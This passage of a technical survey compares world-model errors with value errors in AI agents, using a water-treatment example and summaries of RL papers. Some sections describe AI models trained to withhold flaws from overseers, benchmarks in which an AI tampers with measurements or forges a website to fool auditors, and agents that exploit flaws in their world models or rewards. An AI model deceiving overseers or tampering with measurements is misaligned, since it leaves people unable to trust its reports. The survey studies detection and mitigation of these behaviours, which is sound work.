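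In that experiment, the researchers had trained the errors into the models and had not trained the models to resist such methods. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, 2026) builds harder test cases. Its models look for security flaws in code and report each flaw they find unless they judge that the overseer does not know about it. Finke trained them to resist attempts to extract the withheld information and checked that they could still find the flaws. The strongest model resists extraction substantially better than earlier test models, which makes it a better test for new methods and suggests that the earlier successes came on easier cases.

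### Detecting tampering with several measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests a specific version of the idea. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted set of simple examples, people understand what happened and the measurements are always right. In the untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes all positive although the outcome did not occur, and the paper calls these cases fake positives. The detector trains without the true answers for the untrusted set and must then score real positives higher than fake ones.

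In the simplest of their four datasets, short Python programs guard or rob a vault that contains a diamond. The measurements are the vault's maximum shine and hardness, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, a rock of the same hardness remains, and other code makes the vault report the right shine and description. The second dataset contains stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and may forge a bank's website to fool the auditors. In the third, the question is whether a text meets a condition that would trigger certain changes to it, and other changes can look the same. The fourth contains programs that pass all their tests but may still be wrong.

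The detectors start from a language model that Roger and colleagues trained to predict the sensor measurements, including the false ones, which makes it a world model in the sense used here. The hope is that a model cannot predict a faked reading without representing the tampering somewhere in its activations. The accuracy scores in the table give the chance that the model rates a random positive measurement above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

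| Dataset | Training examples | Share that are fake positives | Accuracy in predicting single measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 | 8% | 0.97 |
| Stories about profit targets | 3,825 | 13% | 0.92 |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 2% | 0.84 |
| Program correctness | 113,560 | 4.5% | 0.77 |

One technique trains a classifier on the model's activations to separate trusted cases from cases where the measurements disagree. Something must have interfered with at least one measurement when they disagree, so the technique then looks for the same signal in cases where all the measurements are positive. A second, "dirtiness probing", learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake positives look stranger. A third removes the direction in the activations that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, so that a classifier trained on the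 trusted examples has to rely on something else, which may be the real outcome.

On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, though the paper says in one place that they came close to a classifier trained on the true answers and in another that they fell well short of it. On the stories, the technique based on disagreement did best but was far from perfect. A classifier trained only on the trusted stories did clearly worse than chance, so some feature that indicated success in the simple stories indicated failure in the harder ones. The disagreement technique also beat the baselines on text properties. On program correctness, no technique came near the classifier trained on the true answers, and the baselines beat most of the new methods. The language model was also poor at predicting test results there, so it may not have contained the knowledge that the detectors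 were meant to find.

The disagreement technique would be useless for a plant with a single probe, because it needs several measurements and some failed or partial tampering to learn from. If the chemical sometimes coated two instruments out of three, a detector could learn from those cases to recognize days when the chemical coated all three. Roger and colleagues consider two of their datasets, text properties and program correctness, less realistic because failed tampering leaves no strong traces in them.

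All four datasets also require a trusted set, which serves the same purpose as Everitt and colleagues' reliable vantage points. Roger and colleagues created the discrepancies themselves instead of training an AI to produce them. An agent that chose among many plans and needed a detector's approval to proceed would tend to find the kinds of tampering that the detector misses.

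## Whether a wrong prediction can be treated as a wrong value

Evidence cannot correct an agent whose readings fit its false prediction, so a defender of value uncertainty might try to treat the false prediction as a wrong value instead. The water-treatment agent doses the city because it wrongly expects the dose to work. An agent that predicted correctly but had the wrong values could make the same choice. If every error in a world model leads to the same choices as some error in values, a broad enough prior over values might cover both kinds of error.

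### Choices depend on beliefs and values together

Decision theorists since Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage have hoped to work out a person's beliefs from the bets she accepts. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a one-line reason why this is difficult. Let p(s) be her probability for each possible state of the world *s*, and let f(s) be what option *f* gives her in that state. Suppose every state has some probability under *p*, and take any other distribution *q* of which this is also true. Then

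Σ_s p(s) u(f(s)) = Σ_s q(s) [p(s)/q(s)] u(f(s))

The left side is the expected utility of *f* for someone with beliefs *p* and utility *u*. The right side is its expected utility for someone with beliefs *q*, whose utility in each state is *u* multiplied by p(s)/q(s). These two people rate every option identically, so we can't use their choices among such options to tell them apart or to infer their beliefs separately from their utilities.

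In the water plant example, there are two possible states: the new dose would work, or it would fail. The agent gives these states probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but the true probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. Under its first value hypothesis, it rates Plan A, the established treatment, at 0.70 and Plan B, the new dose, at 0.99. A second agent with the true probabilities would give exactly the same ratings if it multiplied all utilities by 9.9 in the first state and by about 0.011 in the second. It would know that the dose usually fails, but it would care roughly 890 times as much about the water supply in the first state as in the second, even under Plan A, when nobody uses the dose.

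Some state-dependent utilities are less strange. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed. She privately gives him a 10 percent chance of recovery. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they can enjoy it together. If it is worth twice as much, she will bet as though his chance were about 18 percent. Savage conceded in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious", though he was willing to live with it until somebody found a better approach.

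Extra data can separate beliefs from values. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial with a 50 percent chance of receiving a placebo, and his wife thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 40 percent. Tsakas would have her bet on which pill he received, once assuming he recovers and once assuming he doesn't. With his health settled in each case, she has no stake in which pill it was, so these bets reveal her beliefs. She gives the placebo a 20 percent chance if he recovers and 60 percent if he doesn't. Given the known 50 percent, these answers fit only one set of beliefs about his recovery, in which his chance is 40 percent on the drug and 10 percent on the placebo. The method still needs the untestable assumption that she doesn't care about the pill itself, but this is easier to accept than the assumption that she doesn't care about her husband's health.

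Many theorists hold that choices can reveal a person's beliefs only when the person can influence which state occurs, for example by paying for treatment. Baccelli argues that such influence is sufficient under certain assumptions but not necessary, and that beliefs are harder to identify from choices under expected utility than under rival theories.

If an AI has a separate world model, its designers can look up its predictions instead of inferring them from its choices. Nobody can look up a person's predictions in this way, which is why the agent could misread the operator's refusals of the new dose.

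### World models that reverse a ranking

Baccelli's equality concerns a choice among fixed bets, but an agent's actions usually also affect which situations it faces later. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares errors in predictions with errors in rewards for agents of this kind. Write J_T(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π if the transition probabilities are T. Two transition models T and T′ are *exploitable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

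J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real world and T′ is the agent's model, then π is better in reality but the agent ranks π′ higher. In the water plant example, π is the established treatment and π′ is the new dose. This definition is broader than model exploitation as used so far, because it requires only that such a pair of policies exists. The agent might never choose π′ if it ranks a third policy above both.

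The main theorem is that any pair of models is exploitable unless the two are equivalent or either is trivial. It applies when the set of policies contains at least one policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. A model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If the two models differ on which changes are improvements, then some change raises the policy's value in one model and lowers it in the other, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. Suppose instead that the same small changes are improvements in both models throughout some region of policies, however small the region. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so this agreement extends to all policies, and the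 models are equivalent.

Restricting the agent to good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best achievable value. It also covers the set of nearly deterministic policies.

The result is less alarming than the paper's title. Two models that aren't equivalent already rank some policies differently. The theorem adds that they must rank some policies in opposite orders, so the difference can't just be that one model ranks as equal some policies that the other doesn't. It puts no lower limit on the size of the reversal, and the paper concedes that small, rare reversals probably don't matter for safety.

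An earlier theorem by Skalse and colleagues guarantees that, for any finite list of policies, any reward function has a different, non-trivial stand-in that reverses no pair on the list, with one minor exception that the 2026 paper adds. World models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies, one of which always earns the full reward, one nothing and one something in between. It is harmless, because the guarantee fails only in that every possible world model ranks these policies correctly and so none gives a different ranking.

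### A reward that reproduces the mistake

The same paper proves that each case of exploitation yields a case of reward hacking, which it defines in the same way but with two reward functions in one environment instead of two world models. Let F_T^π(s,a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action *a* in state *s* in the real world, with later visits discounted. Then define a new reward

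R′(s,a) = F_T^π′(s,a) − F_T^π(s,a)

R′ scores each thing a policy can do by how much more often the worse policy really does it than the better one. Under R′, the worse policy beats the better one by the sum of the squares of these differences, which must be positive. So an agent with perfect predictions and the reward R′ would rank the two policies the wrong way round, as the agent with the false world model does.

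For the water plant, ignore discounting and count each action and each outcome once. Plan B really leads to a successful dose one time in ten and to a failed one nine times in ten. R′ is then

| What happens | Constructed reward R′ |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses Plan A | −1 |
| The established treatment delivers its usual result | −1 |
| The agent chooses Plan B | +1 |
| The dose works | +0.10 |
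| The dose fails | +0.90 |

Plan B scores 1.82 and Plan A scores −2. The reward for a failed dose is nine times the reward for a successful one, only because failure is nine times as common.

Nobody would include R′ in a prior over human values, because it depends on the two policies being compared and how often each really leads to each outcome, not on what the citizens want. To write R′ down, the designers would need the true probabilities, which they could use to correct the world model instead. Including R′ would not help the agent either, since R′ favors the wrong plan.

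The match is also limited to one pair of policies. R′ may rank other policies differently from the false model, whereas Baccelli's rescaled utilities reproduce every choice among his fixed bets.

Some reward errors have no equivalent prediction error. In the paper's counterexample, one reward function gives 1 whenever the agent takes action A, and the other gives 1 whenever it takes action B, regardless of the state. Always taking action A is the best policy under the first reward and the worst under the second. No false transition model can produce this reversal, because neither reward depends on where the actions lead.

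### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

Since exact agreement is too much to ask, the paper also considers reversals larger than a tolerance ε, where the real world prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error over all states and actions, measured as the largest difference between the true and predicted probability of any set of next states. No reversal of this size can occur if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to an agent with discount factor γ, is at most

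H(ε,δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so a model error of 1 percent allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.01 percent allows 101.

| Largest error in the model | Tolerated reversal 0.1 | Tolerated reversal 1 | Tolerated reversal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 steps | 4.2 steps | 10.3 steps |
| 1% | 3.7 steps | 11 steps | 25.4 steps |
| 0.01% | 32.2 steps | 101 steps | 226.6 steps |

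Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about tenfold, because errors build up over a plan and a longer horizon also leaves more reward to lose after each mistake.

A simple case shows that the formula is tight. An agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action keeps it there, and the other has a 1 percent chance each time of moving it permanently to a state that gives no reward. The agent's model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action has a true value of 11 and always taking the risky one has a true value of 10, but the model reverses these values. At any longer horizon, the reversal is greater than 1.

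A reversal counts only if both margins exceed the tolerance, so a tolerance of 1 does not limit the agent's loss to 1. If the model barely prefers the worse policy, the inequality behind the formula allows a real loss of up to 2.

The harder requirement is δ, the error on the model's worst prediction. In the water plant, that prediction is about the dose, and the error is 0.89. At a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is about two steps, however accurate the model is about everything else. This can't be learned from routine records, just as the robust policy's tolerance couldn't be set from them. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so it doesn't cover sensor errors. Planning fewer steps ahead, as some methods do, limits how errors build up but doesn't reduce the first one.

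### Rewards fitted to a flawed model

Adjusting the reward can sometimes make up for bad predictions. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple video game called Shooter, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen fires bullets at three targets near the top. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for a hit or 20 for a bullseye. It learns to predict each pixel of the next image from the pixels around it in the current one. If this neighborhood is too small to include a bullet arriving beneath a target, the agent predicts a garbled explosion that never occurs in the real game.

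The game's rules don't determine what reward the agent's reward function should give such an image, since a reward function can be right about every screen that really occurs and give this one any score. For planning, the best score is 20, because in this particular model the garbled image means that a bullet has hit a bullseye.

Talvitie's method runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. The reward function then learns to match the model's image at each step with the reward the real game paid at that step. The quantity it tries to reduce is

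Σ_t γ^(t−1) E|R(s_t,a_t) − R̂(z_t,a_t)|

where s_t is the real state, z_t is the state the model has reached after the same actions, R is the true reward and R̂ is the learned one. Talvitie proves that this total limits the error in the values the agent uses to plan, provided that the game is deterministic and that the simulated runs choose their actions without looking at the current state. A model can therefore predict the wrong images and still be useful, as long as the rewards come out right.

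The experiments compared this reward function with one trained only on real screens and with a "perfect" one that checks for proper explosions in the three target positions. Before each move, the agent simulated 50 random 20-step continuations for every available action. Talvitie tested two ways of training the model, one that used only real screens as inputs and one that also taught the model to recover from its own errors. Each result was averaged over 50 trials.

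When the model's input included enough pixels to predict perfectly, the first training method worked about as well as having a perfect model. With the smaller neighborhood, the "perfect" reward function failed under both training methods. It identified hits by an explosion that the model could not generate, so it never registered a hit. The reward function trained on real screens did better but still poorly. When Talvitie combined the error-recovering model with the reward function trained on the model's own images, the agent performed about as well as one planning with a perfect model.

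This is a success for restatement, because changing the reward repaired the agent's decisions while the predictions stayed wrong. However, the agent learned from the game what each sequence of actions really earned. The method also requires restarting the game from chosen situations, which in these experiments came from following the best policy. To use it for the water plant, someone would have to dose real water, see it fail, and attach a low reward to the state labelled "clean" in the model. That reward would be useless with any other world model, and it would misrepresent what the citizens want.

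### Using people's judgements to correct predictions

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses a tool from value learning to repair a world model. In ordinary preference learning, people compare two short sequences of behavior and the system learns a reward function that explains their choices. RENEW instead collects judgments of which sequence is more realistic and trains the transition model on them.

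In one example, a model of a maze wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. People who are asked which run is better at the task may pick the shorter one. Treating that answer as information about values makes the prediction error more harmful, because a reward function learned from it would encourage the agent to use the false shortcut. If people are asked which run is more realistic, they will pick the one that goes around the wall.

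To learn from the second kind of answer, the method gives each sequence σ a score ℓ(σ), the logarithm of the probability that the world model assigns to its transitions. The chance that people prefer σ₀ to σ₁ is then

1 / (1 + exp[ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)])

Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the sequences that people find realistic. A single yes-or-no answer contains little information about a whole transition model, so learning one from scratch this way takes many of them. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a model trained on a million comparisons had an error of 0.0181, and one trained on 1,000 real transitions had an error of 0.0198.

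RENEW makes better use of the comparisons by starting from a trained model and concentrating on places where several copies of it disagree. In the maze experiments, each copy first learned from 500 real transitions, and the repair then used 1,600 comparisons. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Maze | Before repair | Comparisons spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
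| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

With 100,000 comparisons on Sokoban, spreading them evenly raised the trained model's error from 0.0377 to 0.0428, while RENEW lowered it to 0.0257.

A program that knew the true transitions made every comparison without mistakes, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with human answers. They also measure the accuracy of predictions, not the quality of plans made with them. Even the most accurate repaired model in the table gets nearly 3 percent of transitions wrong. If it makes just one of those errors with high confidence, δ is close to 1 and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is only two steps.

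Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim at obvious violations of everyday physics and exclude subtler matters such as fluid dynamics. People can see that a wall is solid, but they can't judge by looking whether a chemical will corrode a pipe. A corrosion expert might be able to, but RENEW would not prioritize showing her that case if all copies of the model made the same confident error.

### Rewards that absorb people's predictions

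A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat a prediction as a value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sees a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but expect them to keep her healthy. If the assistant wrongly assumes she likes them, it will keep cooking vegetables instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

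A common method of learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people choose the sequence with more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the reward they expect after the sequence ends. They prove that if people compare single steps, the data are unlimited, and the comparisons link all the states to one another, the learned reward for each state equals a constant plus the state's value, meaning the total future reward people expect from it. The learned reward then consists of people's predictions about what each state leads to.

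Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and then a goal that gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps moving toward the goal averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5, because people see it as progress. Under this learned reward, the agent gets 5 per step by staying there, compared with about 1.03 by going on to the goal. It therefore stays forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

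People's predictions in this example are correct. The intermediate state is valuable to someone who intends to move on, and it becomes worthless only when the agent treats it as an end. Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

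Knox and colleagues found a less damaging version of the mistake. If the learned reward exactly equals each action's advantage (how much worse the action is than the best one available), the best policies don't change. But in their experiments, agents did badly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

A false prediction is also harder to correct once an agent has learned it as a value. Suppose the water plant's operators prefer situations in which the probe reads "clean" because they expect good water to follow. An agent that learns their preferences as rewards will value the reading itself. If it later discovers that the chemical coats the probe, its improved world model won't correct the mistake, because the operators' outdated prediction is now part of its reward function. New evidence could change the prediction if it were stored in the world model instead, provided the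 agent had some alternative to it.

### When restating the error helps

Suppose the designers of the water-treatment agent try to cancel its false prediction with a value hypothesis. They leave the world model's probability that the dose will work at 99 percent, and add a hypothesis that multiplies all utilities by about 0.10 if the dose would work and by 90 if it would fail. This is Baccelli's rescaling in reverse. Under the new hypothesis, Plan A scores 0.70 and Plan B scores 0.10, as they would with correct predictions. If the original hypothesis has the rest of the weight, the agent chooses Plan A once the new hypothesis has more than about 33 percent of the weight. A second world model with the true probabilities would need the same weight, because the calculation is the same.

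The two differ once evidence arrives. A failed trial in the sealed tank raises the weight of the second world model, but the agent has no reason to treat the failure as evidence about what people want. Evidence about people would remove the protection, because the citizens do not care 890 times as much about their water in a world where the dose would fail. As the agent understood them better, it would give the invented hypothesis less weight, and eventually it would dose the city.

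The agent would also keep telling its operators that the dose is 99 percent likely to work. Tsakas makes a similar point against theorists who see no need to separate beliefs from utilities. People often want an expert's beliefs for their own decisions, as when an investor asks about future house prices, and beliefs that merely fit the expert's choices are no use to them.

No rescaling can help if the world model gives the real outcome a probability of zero. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. Even a value hypothesis that put enormous weight on pedestrians' lives would not have stopped the car, because its model had no pedestrian there.

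Restating a prediction error as a value error is therefore useful when somebody already has information about the error and it can conveniently be recorded in the value function. Talvitie's reward function got that information from the real game. Similarly, designers who know that a type of chemical often fails could set a heavy penalty for failure, which works if the world model gives failure a large enough probability. When nobody knows that the prediction is wrong, a value function that compensates for the error is one of countless hypotheses that don't describe what anyone wants, so studying what people want gives the agent no reason to favor it.

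## What experiments with learned world models show

Many machine-learning experiments put an agent in the position of the water-treatment agent, but without the doubt about values. The agent usually receives the correct reward, so only its world model can be wrong, and failures caused by that model can't be blamed on a mistaken guess about what people want.

These experiments belong to model-based reinforcement learning. The agent acts in an environment, usually a game or a physics simulator that stands in for reality, and records what happens. A neural network learns from the records to predict the next state from the current state and action. The agent then searches for a policy that earns a high reward inside the network's predictions, and the researchers run that policy in the real environment. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*,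 describe the risk with the inequality

η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − C

where η̂(π) is the total reward that the model predicts for policy π, η(π) is what the policy earns in reality, and C limits the overestimate. A large gap between the two is a warning sign of model exploitation. It is not proof, because an overrated policy may still be the best one available.

### An agent trained inside its own model of a game

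The best-known example is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 consecutive runs counts as solving the task.

The world model learned from 10,000 runs by a player that moved at random. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers. Another predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable parameters then learned to dodge by training entirely inside these predictions.

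In early attempts, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. This trick doesn't work in the real game. The model's data came from a random player that had never moved this way, so the controller had reached states for which the model had no good data. The controller also had access to the model's internal memory, which made flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still presents the case as an example of an agent exploiting the model instead of playing the game.

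As a remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber added noise to the simulation. The model gives a probability distribution over next images, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the simulation draws from it. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
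| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost 11 times as long in the model as in the real game. A player that moved at random averaged 210 time steps in the real game, slightly more than this controller. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller easily passed the 750-step mark in the real game.

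Scores inside the model fall steadily as higher temperatures add noise, so choosing a temperature by those scores would have meant picking 0.10, the worst setting. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best one.

The two lowest rows of scores also combine exploitation with an error that the controller did not have to search for. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, explains that at a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the player does. Nearly every policy then gets a perfect score, and the controller has nothing to learn. This is a consequence error, but the vanishing fireball is the clearer case of exploitation because the controller had to find the movements that produced it.

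In the same paper, a car-racing agent used a similar world model without this failure. Its controller took the model's internal state as an extra input but was scored on the real track, so a false prediction could make the agent drive worse but could not give bad driving a high score. The controller averaged 906, compared with 632 for one that saw only the compressed images.

### Averaging over several world models

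Raising the temperature makes every prediction noisier, including those that were right. An ensemble is more selective. It consists of several world models that learn the same environment separately, and ideally they agree where the records are plentiful and differ where the records are thin. This is how a joint prior over world models is supposed to protect an agent on untried plans. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common measure of the disagreement among M models,

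u(s,a) = (1/M) Σ_m ‖f_m(s,a) − μ(s,a)‖²

where f_m(s,a) is the next state that model *m* predicts after action *a* in state *s*, and μ(s,a) is the average of those predictions.

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, tested an ensemble of networks on six simulated bodies, including a swimmer, a hopper and a humanoid. The agent knew the reward function but had to learn the physics. When it used a single network to model the physics, its policy tended to move into regions with little data, and training on the harder tasks became unstable. The usual safeguards against overfitting did not prevent this, because they check a model on data similar to its training data, and the search for a better policy leads away from such data. Stopping the search when the predicted score stopped improving was not enough either, because the score came from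 the same network and contained the same errors.

In their method, all the networks learn from the same records but start from different random weights and get the data in a different order. At each simulated step, one network chosen at random predicts what happens next. After every five policy updates, the agent checks in what share of the models the policy has improved, and it continues updating as long as that share is above 70 percent. With ten models, that would mean at least eight.

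Kurutach and colleagues report that this agent matched leading methods that use no world model, with about a hundredth of the data. The ensemble was not the only cause, since they also switched to a more stable method for improving the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) reports similar reductions in data with networks that each predict a probability distribution. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal, the agent needed 8 times fewer samples than one standard method and 125 times fewer than another. Variants of this design are still widely used. These results show that an agent can plan well with an imperfect ensemble, but needing less data is only indirect evidence about whether the agent exploits the model's errors.

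Many of these experiments also differ from the joint rule in how they use the ensemble. Under a joint prior, one world model is true for the whole plan, so an agent following the rule would draw one model, use it for a whole simulated run, and average over many such runs. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that drawing a new model at every step gives a different objective, because the steps in a run no longer share one model.

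An agent can badly misjudge a plan if it draws a new world model at each step instead of keeping one for the whole run. Suppose the water-treatment agent has two equally likely world models, one in which the new dose always works and one in which it never does. A plan succeeds if at least one of ten daily doses works. If the agent keeps one model for the whole run, the plan has a 50 percent chance of success. If it draws a new model each day, the chance appears to be 99.9 percent. For a plan that needs all ten doses to work, drawing a new model each day lowers the apparent chance from 50 percent to 0.1 percent. Kurutach and colleagues' agent draws a new model at each step, so its results are weak evidence of how well the joint rule would do. Frauenknecht and colleagues show that on a simple random walk this way of sampling greatly overstates how random the environment is.

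### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble cannot warn the agent about a mistake that all its members make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out the algebra for a group of judges that score an AI system's answers, and the same reasoning applies to world models. Suppose there are J models, each with an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The expected disagreement among the models is

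σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

and the expected squared error of their average prediction is

σ² [1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J

These two quantities always add up to σ². So if the models are equally inaccurate individually, their average is less accurate when they disagree less. The table shows this for five models with σ² = 1.

| Correlation between errors | Disagreement | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
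| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

World models are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same records with the same kind of network. If the water plant has only used low doses, five networks may all extend the same straight line to high ones. Their predictions for high doses would then agree closely and all be wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* concludes that scores and disagreement within the group cannot reveal such an error without outside evidence or further assumptions. The plant could get outside evidence from the sealed tank.

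Recent tests of whether disagreement tracks error have had mixed results. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a published world model for a robot. Disagreement still tracked error after the analysis held constant the simulated run and how far ahead the model was predicting, so it did more than pick out difficult runs. For predictions one step ahead, the correlation was 0.995 after controlling for the robot's commanded speed and the difficulty of the episode. A stricter test, fixed in advance, required disagreement to clearly beat a rival index at a majority of four prediction lengths, but it did so at only one. According to the paper, nobody had checked beforehand whether the test could detect a difference of the size in question.

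*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement ranked errors well near the training data and worse away from it. Adding a measure of how close a case was to the training data, to correct for this, made the ranking worse in both tests on new kinds of cases.

The algebra suggests why both results could hold. Near the records, models differ mainly in how large their errors are, and disagreement and error both rise with σ². Further away, the models may start to make the same mistake, so that ρ rises and disagreement no longer tracks error. An agent searching widely for a better plan spends much of its time far from the records.

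Disagreement can correlate perfectly with the true error and still give the wrong size for it. If disagreement is always a quarter of the true error, it ranks predictions perfectly, but an agent that treats it as the actual error will underestimate its errors by a factor of four. The agent that chose a novel plan from among 2,000 and got far less than it expected made the same mistake. Dual-Frontier's test would also need the size of the error, not only the ranking.

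### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Pessimistic methods lower a plan's score when the models' predictions disagree. Two methods from 2020, MOPO (Yu and colleagues) and MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues), do this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from fixed records and cannot collect more. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows MOPO in a setting with several players. It measures uncertainty by the largest difference between any two models' predictions, which is more cautious than using the average difference.

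Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, provide a direct test of a penalty. Their planner predicts a few steps ahead and uses a learned value function to estimate the reward after that. It scores a plan by

J = Σ_h [γ^h R_h − λ u_h] + γ^H Q_H − λ u_H

where R_h is the predicted reward at step *h*, Q_H is the estimated value of the final state, and λ is 0.01. The uncertainty u is the average of several value estimates multiplied by their standard deviation. So the penalty responds to disagreement among value functions and not directly among world models. "Value" here means expected future reward, and has nothing to do with doubt about what people want.

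They added the same penalty to two existing planners, TD-MPC2 and BMPC, without retraining them. Each benchmark below has eight tasks, and each result comes from three trained agents with ten test runs each. The last row leaves out Reach, a task in which a humanoid robot reaches for a target and scores far higher than on the other tasks.

| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
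|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |
| HumanoidBench without Reach | 150 | 133 | 289 | 370 |

On HumanoidBench, the penalty greatly lowered TD-MPC2's average score, almost entirely because its score on the Reach task fell from 5,037 to 399. The penalty also lowered BMPC's average, but only because of Reach. It raised BMPC's average on the other seven tasks by more than a quarter.

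The form of the penalty may explain part of this. Making a task's rewards ten times larger does the same to the average value estimate and the standard deviation, so the penalty grows a hundredfold. With a λ that suits tasks with small rewards, the penalty can then outweigh the reward in a task with large ones. The penalized criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues had a similar problem because the right λ depended on the units of utility. In Spieler and Behnke's own planner, removing the penalty changed most scores only slightly, but raised the success rate on a button-pressing task from 0.67 to 1.00. They found the penalty more important when the agent also used the planner during training.

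The penalty can also come from comparing the model with real data. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the reward by the logarithm of *p*/*q*, where *p* is the true probability of the next state and *q* is the model's probability. Events that are more likely in the model than in reality then lower a plan's score. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the adjusted total never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, however wrong the model is.

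A one-step version shows the effect on the water plant, with the usual 0.99 predicted and 0.10 true chance that the dose works. The method needs positive rewards, so let a failed dose be worth 0.01 and a successful one 1. The adjusted score is then

0.99 × ln(0.10/0.99) + 0.01 × [ln(0.01) + ln(0.90/0.01)] ≈ −2.27

which corresponds to an expected reward of about 0.10. The true expected reward is 0.109. The established treatment is worth 0.70, so the agent keeps it, even though its world model is as wrong as before.

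This works because the calculation uses the true probability, *p*. In practice, nobody knows *p*, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to tell real transitions from simulated ones and estimate *p*/*q* from its output. They note that the guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal. If a plant has never used the dose, there are no real transitions at that dose to train the classifier on. Their full method, which departs from the theory in several ways, performed about as well as earlier model-based methods and better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

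### Shorter simulations and new data

Ending each simulated run early can keep an agent within the safe horizon from the previous section, but it misses effects that take longer to appear. If a chemical cleans the water today and ruins the pipes in a year, an agent that looks a week ahead will never predict the damage, however good its world model is.

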